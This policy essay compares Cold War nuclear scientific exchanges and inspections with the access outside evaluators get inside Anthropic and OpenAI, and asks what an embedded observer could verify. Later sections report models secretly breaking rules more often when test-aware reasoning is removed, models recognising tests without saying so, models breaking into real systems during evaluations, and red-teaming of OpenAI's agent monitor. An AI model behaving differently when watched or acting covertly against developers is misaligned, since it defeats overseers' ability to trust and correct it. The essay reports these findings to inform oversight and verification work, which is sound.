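Britain began serious work on a bomb before the United States did. Dennis Fakley writes in Los Alamos Science (1983) that the two countries exchanged information until the middle of 1942, but that the British hesitated to merge the projects completely. The American project soon outgrew the British one, and its head, General Leslie Groves, saw little need for the British. Churchill and Roosevelt nevertheless agreed at Quebec in August 1943 that the two countries would work together, and the first British scientists reached Los Alamos that winter.

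Los Alamos National Laboratory counts fifteen British nationals in the mission. Refugees such as Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, whose 1940 memorandum had shown how little uranium a bomb would need, came with them. They joined the laboratory's ordinary teams and worked on the same problems as their colleagues, such as how to arrange explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. But Groves kept most of them away from the factories that made the plutonium.

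One of the refugees, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. Peierls had recruited him to the British project in 1941 and became his friend and mentor, according to CERN Courier. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* records that he later confessed to having spied for the Soviets since 1942. The Americans had relied on a British assurance that he was not a security risk. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos and joined the Theoretical Division under Hans Bethe, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Most scientists there knew only their own part of the work, but Oppenheimer drew Fuchs into discussions of all of it, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. An estimate in Physics Today is that his spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. Fuchs needed the same access for his work on the bomb as for his spying, so the Americans could hardly have limited the damage without losing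 much of that work.

The mission ended before anyone caught Fuchs, so his spying was not the reason. In early 1946 Britain arrested another physicist, Alan Nunn May, who had passed secrets to the Soviets from a laboratory in Montreal. Congress was already writing a law to keep the bomb in American hands, and the case strengthened support for it. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill. The resulting McMahon Act of August 1946 forbade sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain.

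The British could still use what they had learned, despite the law. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested it in October 1952. American codebreakers had exposed Fuchs, and his arrest in early 1950 helped end talks on renewing the partnership. Full cooperation did not resume until 1958.

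### Measuring each other's explosions

Soviet and American scientists began regularly visiting each other's institutes under a 1959 agreement between their academies of sciences. Each academy hosted a small number of the other's researchers every year, some for months at a time. The weapons laboratories stayed closed to these visitors. The visits continued through several crises. When Moscow exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1980, the American academy suspended joint seminars but let individual exchanges continue.

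In May 1986 the Soviet Academy made an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that on 9 July a team from three American universities set up the first of three earthquake-monitoring stations near the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, one of the Council's scientists, hoped to show that such stations could monitor a ban on nuclear tests, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. The Reagan administration, which opposed a ban, had no part in the agreement.

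The Soviet Union had paused its testing, so at first the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test, because Soviet law still made it a crime to let seismic records of a Soviet nuclear explosion leave the country. But the team could study earthquakes and ordinary blasts to learn how well the local rock carried vibrations. It carried them better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger on a distant seismometer than an American bomb of the same size.

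Washington had accused Moscow of testing bombs above the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, which neither country had ratified. The two governments decided to settle the argument with a Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and four weeks later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened.

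In a Russian account of the seismic project, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) write that it helped show the accusations were mistaken and got the stalled talks moving. They conclude that scientists can achieve what politicians cannot. This is probably too generous to the scientists, since Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a test ban and could have kept the seismologists out. Still, the Soviet Union benefited from letting foreigners in, because their measurements helped clear it of a charge when its own denials could not. New verification rules followed, and the 1974 treaty came into force in December 1990.

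### Russia's secret cities

The experiment also introduced the two countries' weapons designers to each other. *Doomed to Cooperate*, a PONARS Eurasia notice of a book in which American and Russian scientists tell their story, traces the scientists' later collaboration to the experiment. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992.

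In February of that year, the directors of the two Russian weapons design laboratories visited the two American ones, Los Alamos and Livermore. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, then visited the Russian laboratories in the formerly secret cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential* notes that the Soviet Union had dissolved less than two months earlier.

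The Soviet collapse gave both sides an urgent problem. It put at risk thousands of nuclear weapons and enough material for tens of thousands more, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. Guards and scientists were going unpaid. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by carrying it out in small amounts.

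The scientists began with joint physics experiments and moved on to security. Americans helped Russian sites install fences, cameras and radiation detectors, and keep better count of their uranium and plutonium. Meanwhile, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other donors paid for science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, which gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Tens of thousands took part, many part-time. The donors could audit the projects and visit where the work was done, but this gave them no right to inspect Russia's weapons work.

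In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) finds that over nearly 25 years none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came true. It had no serious accident and lost very little material, and nobody stole or sold a weapon. He adds that neither side compromised its secrets. Hecker helped to found the programme, and Russia's own guards and officials deserve some of the credit, so we cannot tell from his account how much the Americans prevented. But the danger was real, and the fences and detectors clearly improved security at sites that had lacked them.

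Over time the American and Russian governments came to want different kinds of cooperation. Hecker writes that after the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, the United States would still work on security but held back approval for science and nuclear energy projects. Russia wanted those projects and had lost interest in American help with its own security, and each government treated the work the other wanted as a favour to the other side.

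In the first half of 2014, the US Energy Department slowed projects that would have sent American and Russian scientists to each other's laboratories, the Pulitzer Center reported. Russia ended most of the remaining security work that December. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, blamed the break on visits the department had cancelled, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). An American official worried about whether anyone would maintain the new fences and cameras. In autumn 2016, Russia ended an agreement on joint nuclear research and suspended another on disposing of surplus plutonium (Hecker 2016).

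### The Chinese exchange

The American exchange with China depended on one physicist, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai. He visited Los Alamos in July 1978 with a delegation of 12 Chinese scientists. He already had a friend there, Ray Nix, with whom he had worked in Copenhagen in 1964. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Yang, who had close ties to China's bomb programme, spent the next 16 years arranging visits between the two countries' weapons establishments.

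In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and, with his hosts' permission, took some drill cores home for Los Alamos to analyse. Another American group toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990. Three of its five members were associated with American intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists at Los Alamos.

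Some Chinese scientists stayed much longer at Los Alamos, but they worked in an open physics facility outside its secret areas. In 1981 China's vice premier, Fang Yi, asked the facility's director, Louis Rosen, how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised him to send hundreds of bright young scientists abroad for at least a year, and Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some. One of those who came, Sun Zuxun, later ran China's main civilian nuclear research institute and led the group that laid the foundations of the country's system for guarding nuclear material.

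The American and Chinese governments approved a formal laboratory exchange in 1994. It was narrower than the American exchange with Russia, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). It covered arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States sent no money to China. Officials from six American agencies and offices supervised it. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads.

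The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in June 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault with real nuclear material and the instruments to measure it, and the Americans supplied sensors and software to guard it. China refused other projects. For example, the institute that had run its nuclear tests turned down a joint study of mining explosions because the data might have helped outsiders work out the size of past Chinese tests. Hecker, however, complained that supervision from Washington made the Americans lose the close ties they had already built with Chinese weapons scientists.

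### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. Three years later a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox extended its investigation of lost missile technology to the warhead case. The committee claimed that China had stolen secrets of seven American warheads. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, its report's account of the losses, lists "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American weapons laboratories among China's methods.

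The New York Times published the espionage story on 6 March 1999, and two days later the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer but never with giving them to China. At their request, he was held in solitary confinement until he pleaded guilty to one count and the judge released him with an apology. The newspaper later admitted its coverage had fallen short. Hecker, Lee's former director, thinks the plea understated serious security breaches. But Lee was an American employee, and his case did not show that a visiting scientist had stolen anything.

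China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and Washington discouraged its own scientists from seeking any. Hecker quotes scholars at Stanford who found that the Cox Report got important facts wrong and drew unsupported conclusions. A rebuttal, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, argues that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the beginning. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took a middle position, finding that China had obtained warhead information through espionage and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. It also warned against abandoning scientific contacts.

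The dates support the programme's defenders, because the informant came forward in 1995 and the formal exchange held its first workshop in 1996. The exchange therefore cannot have been the source of the information he revealed. The earlier, looser visits could have been, though nobody has publicly proved that they were.

Hecker also argues that China's scientists mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories recruited people and organised research, because that knowledge would stay useful longer than any particular design. Their academy later rebuilt itself as a modern scientific laboratory, with a graduate school that had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Hecker takes this as evidence that China did not succeed simply by stealing. A security official might answer that a rival used the visits to learn, legally, something more valuable than a weapon design.

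The worry is greater when one side is well ahead. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists met roughly as equals. China had carried out about 45, and Hecker accepts that it had more to learn. A leading state's AI laboratory would be in a position much like that of Los Alamos with China. A resident observer would learn how its researchers choose and run experiments, even without seeing any secret code.

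### Why a colleague is not an inspector

In 1994, before Hecker's first visit to the Chinese weapons academy, Yang Fujia told him that he could deal with the academy directly if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. Yang said there could be "no mixing" of the two roles.

Hecker went as a scientist that October, with four colleagues. Their hosts in Mianyang, in the hills of Sichuan, talked openly about their work, and even about the Tiananmen Square protests. They said they wanted to carry out a few more nuclear tests before a ban, but didn't mention that they were about to carry out one that week. On 7 October the academy exploded a device at Lop Nur to try out the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. China had not promised to stop testing. But even though Hecker ran a bomb laboratory himself and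 had friendly hosts, he did not know at the time about the most important thing the academy did during his visit.

His visit was useful to Washington. He sent the Energy Department a detailed report, and he and his colleagues had seen more of China's weapons establishment than any Americans before them. They had learned, for instance, that the academy was working out how to maintain its warheads once nuclear testing stopped, much as the American laboratories were. In 1997 the American embassy described one of the exchange's workshops as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work, according to Prindle. A government can use such knowledge to judge whether a later report or rumour is plausible, and it also has someone to call with questions.

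A state cannot rely on a visiting scientist to report a breach. The resident inspectors at Votkinsk had to write up their measurements every month, under a treaty that specified what the plant could not ship. The scientists had no list of forbidden acts and no right to demand an answer. Anyone who publicly accused his hosts would also have risked losing future invitations for himself and the other scientists.

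Personal trust survived the break between the laboratories but was not enough to repair it. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, who had received him in Mianyang ten years earlier, and both men wanted to start again. But China's General Qian Shaojun first wanted a letter from the American government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get officials to agree that it had been legal, but after the Cox Report he could not get them to call it beneficial, and the letter was never sent. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that a decade later the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the exchange to resume, starting with less sensitive work.

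American laboratories continued to work with China's civilian institutes, and helped to secure radioactive material near the sites of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. China's weapons scientists had also begun working with their Russian counterparts in the early 1990s, at about the same time as the Americans did, and the Chinese and Russian governments continued to support this work. In June 2020 the head of the Chinese academy sent medical supplies to Russia's two weapons laboratories, with a letter about their long friendship.

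## Which outsiders do AI laboratories already let in?

Two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to let outsiders work inside them and report on what they find, a task that Hecker and his colleagues never had in Mianyang. The companies chose all of these outsiders, and none works for a rival state. But the terms of their access are the best available guide to what a frontier laboratory will let outsiders see and talk about afterwards.

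An embedded evaluator belongs to an independent organisation but works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has gone furthest towards this arrangement.

### Testing from outside

Until 2026 METR mostly worked from its own offices. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company sent it internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees (METR 2025). In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards, over an online connection. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication.

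A few short stays followed the same pattern of deep access and limited disclosure. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose anything it removed.

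By then the break-in at Hugging Face had put Anthropic and OpenAI under pressure to be more open. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

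### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". The team has six members. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

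Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (how their networks are designed) remain off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, lists the same three as examples of what Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its publications. METR can then say publicly what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

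The right to complain about a redaction is valuable because it puts on record that the host has withheld something, as the American commander's protest over the railcar did at Votkinsk. METR's readers may not learn what was redacted, but they can learn that something was and how much the redaction weakens the conclusion.

Anthropic's terms were initially less generous. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. That fear has some basis even when evaluators are honest, because someone could steal the information they hold. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole from METR a key to some public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing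 sensitive.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. A government negotiating for resident observers could start small in the same way, but an evaluator hoping to reach a higher tier has a reason not to annoy the company.

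Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because it chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator. Critics have asked how independent that choice was, and some, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It does not appear to need Anthropic's money, since it reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

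### Accenture and the question of other business

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy with about 799,000 employees and a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, said that Faculty, an AI firm Accenture had bought, would lead the work. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether they acted as their developers intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

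Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that supply the AI. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter proposing conditions for an embedded evaluator's independence. They argued that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have significant other business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though the company thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

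The direct payment is probably the smaller problem. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that money, but losing access to a leading supplier of the technology its clients want would be much harder. Accenture can also evaluate other AI developers, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it more suppliers to please.

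By mid-October Anthropic was describing all its partnerships other than METR's as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models from different points in training. Each assessor's access depends on the question it has agreed to study. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has published long extracts from the terms.

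Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will first search training data and records of OpenAI's interventions for signs that training rewarded such behaviour. It will then examine how models behave in tests and in OpenAI's internal use, and publish a report on each stage.

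METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

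Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's tests of a model's behaviour after training are good enough. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second stay of about eight weeks, with broader access, should follow in early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

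Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer informally told an Apollo researcher that someone had turned off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the findings.

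OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This protects OpenAI from careless disclosures, but it also means that an employee can't report something her managers are hiding without the company learning that she has contacted Apollo.

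### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says the November agreements fall far short of that. She notes that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Zvi adds that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

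OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a procedure for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

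The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee does not normally leave after six weeks or need the company's approval to speak to each colleague. But OpenAI has given outside evaluators more freedom to publish since June, when its lawyers had to approve METR's text. Apollo can now publish an unfavourable finding and tell readers when OpenAI has withheld the evidence for it.

OpenAI is also right that standards are scarce. Anthropic made the same point when it appointed Accenture. AVERI, an auditing institute, is trying to supply them. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to adopt these levels.

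### Three dismissals

OpenAI's employees already had reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the break-in from outside.

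Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property, and the researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

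OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and it denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company told The Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI has not publicly explained what else they did.

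Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Even if the dismissals were fully justified, they could discourage its staff from talking to evaluators. The three wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

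This problem would be more serious for a Chinese engineer with a desk at the same company. An American employee who told her too much might lose his job and might also have to convince the FBI that he was not a spy.

### Foreign governments

The British government has more experience testing American models than any other foreign government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science and technology department, tests them before release for skills such as hacking and for how well their safeguards hold up. In May 2025, AISI began weekly attacks on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, using tools unavailable to the public, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a repost of a company announcement.

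AISI has no legal power to demand any of this. It works through voluntary agreements, and the company decides how much time and access it gets. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it released the model even though AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final version. AISI is not publicly known to have staff living or permanently working inside a laboratory, and its voluntary agreements would not oblige a company to take them.

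The European Union has enforcement powers over AI developers but exercises them from a distance. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including American ones. It can demand documents from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer is obeying the rules, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk or to take a model off the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

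Companies have prepared for this mostly by writing documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company assesses risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and was designed to meet the requirements of several laws. The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not provide for stationing officials in laboratories, and the AI Office is not publicly known to have any there.

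The Act would also offer weak protection against a breakout. Its duties for these models apply only if a developer puts the model on the European market, so a model that a company used only internally might escape them. The Act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A state preparing to break an agreement would probably use these kinds of system.

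China's rules have a similar gap. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, regulators can inspect generative AI services offered to the public in China. The provider must explain the source and amount of its training data, how staff labelled it and how its algorithms work, and must give the inspectors technical help. If a service could influence public opinion, it also needs a security assessment, and the provider must register its algorithms. But the measures do not cover research that never reaches the Chinese public, and they give foreign officials no right to inspect anything.

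### How the arrangements compare

| Outsider | Access | Who receives the findings | Right to publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | Anthropic and the public | Yes, with narrow redactions it can contest | Presumably either side |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Meant to be close to an employee's; more limited so far | Mainly Anthropic at this stage | More limited than METR's | Presumably either side |
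| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and approved staff | OpenAI and the public | Two reports, with redactions and a rule on staff conversations | Presumably either side; otherwise ends after four months |
| OpenAI's other assessors | Material for an agreed question | OpenAI, and the public to varying degrees | Varies; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models | Presumably either side |
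| UK AI Security Institute | Models and some non-public tools | The company and the British government | Some results, depending on the agreement | Either side |
| EU AI Office | Documents, and the model if necessary | The European Commission | The Commission decides, but must protect trade secrets | Neither the company nor its home government |
| Chinese regulators | Data and algorithms behind public services | The Chinese government | The government decides | The Chinese government |

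Beijing can read METR's reports like anyone else, but it did not choose METR and cannot ask it to check a rumour. Apollo and Faculty both began in London, so some of the outsiders inside American laboratories may well be foreign nationals, but they do not report to a foreign government.

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators in and control the laptops and logins the evaluators use, so either company could probably end the access in an afternoon. Anthropic already paused external cybersecurity tests in the summer, after three of its models broke into real computer systems during evaluations, and later resumed them with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). The company had a good reason for the pause, but the outside testers had to wait until it was ready to resume.

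A developer cannot dismiss the AI Office in the same way. It could escape the office's supervision only by keeping its models off the European market, and a state close to a decisive advantage might gladly cover the lost sales.

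## What could an observer learn inside a frontier AI laboratory, and what would be missed?

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders can learn inside a laboratory but not from its products. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, in a project separate from that of the embedded team that arrived in mid-October. They published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They also learned of three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October, according to The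 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A rival that studied only public models could easily have missed the speed-up in AI progress. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI still showed no recent speed-up in August. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the public models alone. The internal models made that explanation untenable.

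But two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject met often with METR's staff and gathered data for them. A laboratory preparing a breakout would not give observers this kind of help.

### What she could look at

Even if the Chinese engineer at the American laboratory had all the access that whole-lab inspection would give her, she could not tell from any single record whether the laboratory was keeping its promises. Few people could interpret all the records.

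| Source | What it helps her check | Who could interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing schedules and power use | The size of a training run | A data centre engineer |
| Training configurations and checkpoints | New post-training; unreleased models | Someone who has trained large models |
| Experiment logs | Forbidden research, by people or AI agents | An active AI researcher |
| Code changes | Automated research; new training methods | A programmer with AI experience |
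| Evaluation results | The abilities of an unreleased model | A specialist in testing models |
| Internal messages | Plans, internal use of models, military customers | A fluent reader who knows the laboratory's jargon |
| Meetings | Decisions to start a training run or use a new model | Someone who knows how the laboratory is managed |
| Staff movements and conversation | The existence of a secret team | Anyone who has been there long enough |

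The computing cluster's schedule lists every job, how many chips it used and for how long. An observer can use this to estimate the size of a training run. But the host labels the jobs, and it could mislabel a forbidden run or split it into many smaller jobs.

Power readings offer a partial check on the labels. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND, suggests looking for declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, or chips that draw more power than their declared work needs. Power use can also help distinguish developing a model from running a finished one, but it is too crude to distinguish permitted from forbidden kinds of development. Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then learn what power readings known jobs produce.

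A training configuration is the file that sets a model's size, data and training method, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. By running the same tests on checkpoints from before and after post-training, the engineer could see how much the model had improved. But a configuration records only the instructions someone gave the cluster. To confirm that a particular checkpoint came from that configuration, she would have to rerun part of the training. She also couldn't tell from a folder of checkpoints whether the host had left any out.

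Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that even a secret project is likely to leave a paper trail, because researchers need to remember what they have tried. Making sense of the trail is harder. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. A foreign inspector with less help than METR had would probably find such evidence even harder to interpret.

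Code changes can show whether a person or an AI agent did the work, but counting them can be a very misleading way to measure automated research. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but The Decoder reports that the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a personal note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the extra code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed with the estimate.

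Staff impressions were even less accurate. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as the individuals in it. An observer who heard the figure in conversation and reported it to Beijing could cause a panic.

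Evaluation results are easier to read than code but harder to trust, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when researchers removed any reasoning about being tested from OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which it secretly broke rules rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model mentioned it only 0.8 per cent of the time. Testers who see only a model's answers would miss both effects. Apollo therefore wants them to see the model's written reasoning and internal activity, which a host would be reluctant to show a rival.

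Messages and meetings are the best evidence of what people intend. They may also be the only evidence of military work, because the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes. The engineer would learn more from a message about a defence customer than from a month of power readings. But managers can discuss such a customer over dinner, or give the engineer names that staff don't use in their messages. METR knew Anthropic's unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that the company used other codenames internally, so an observer in the same position could search every message for "Model 3" and find nothing.

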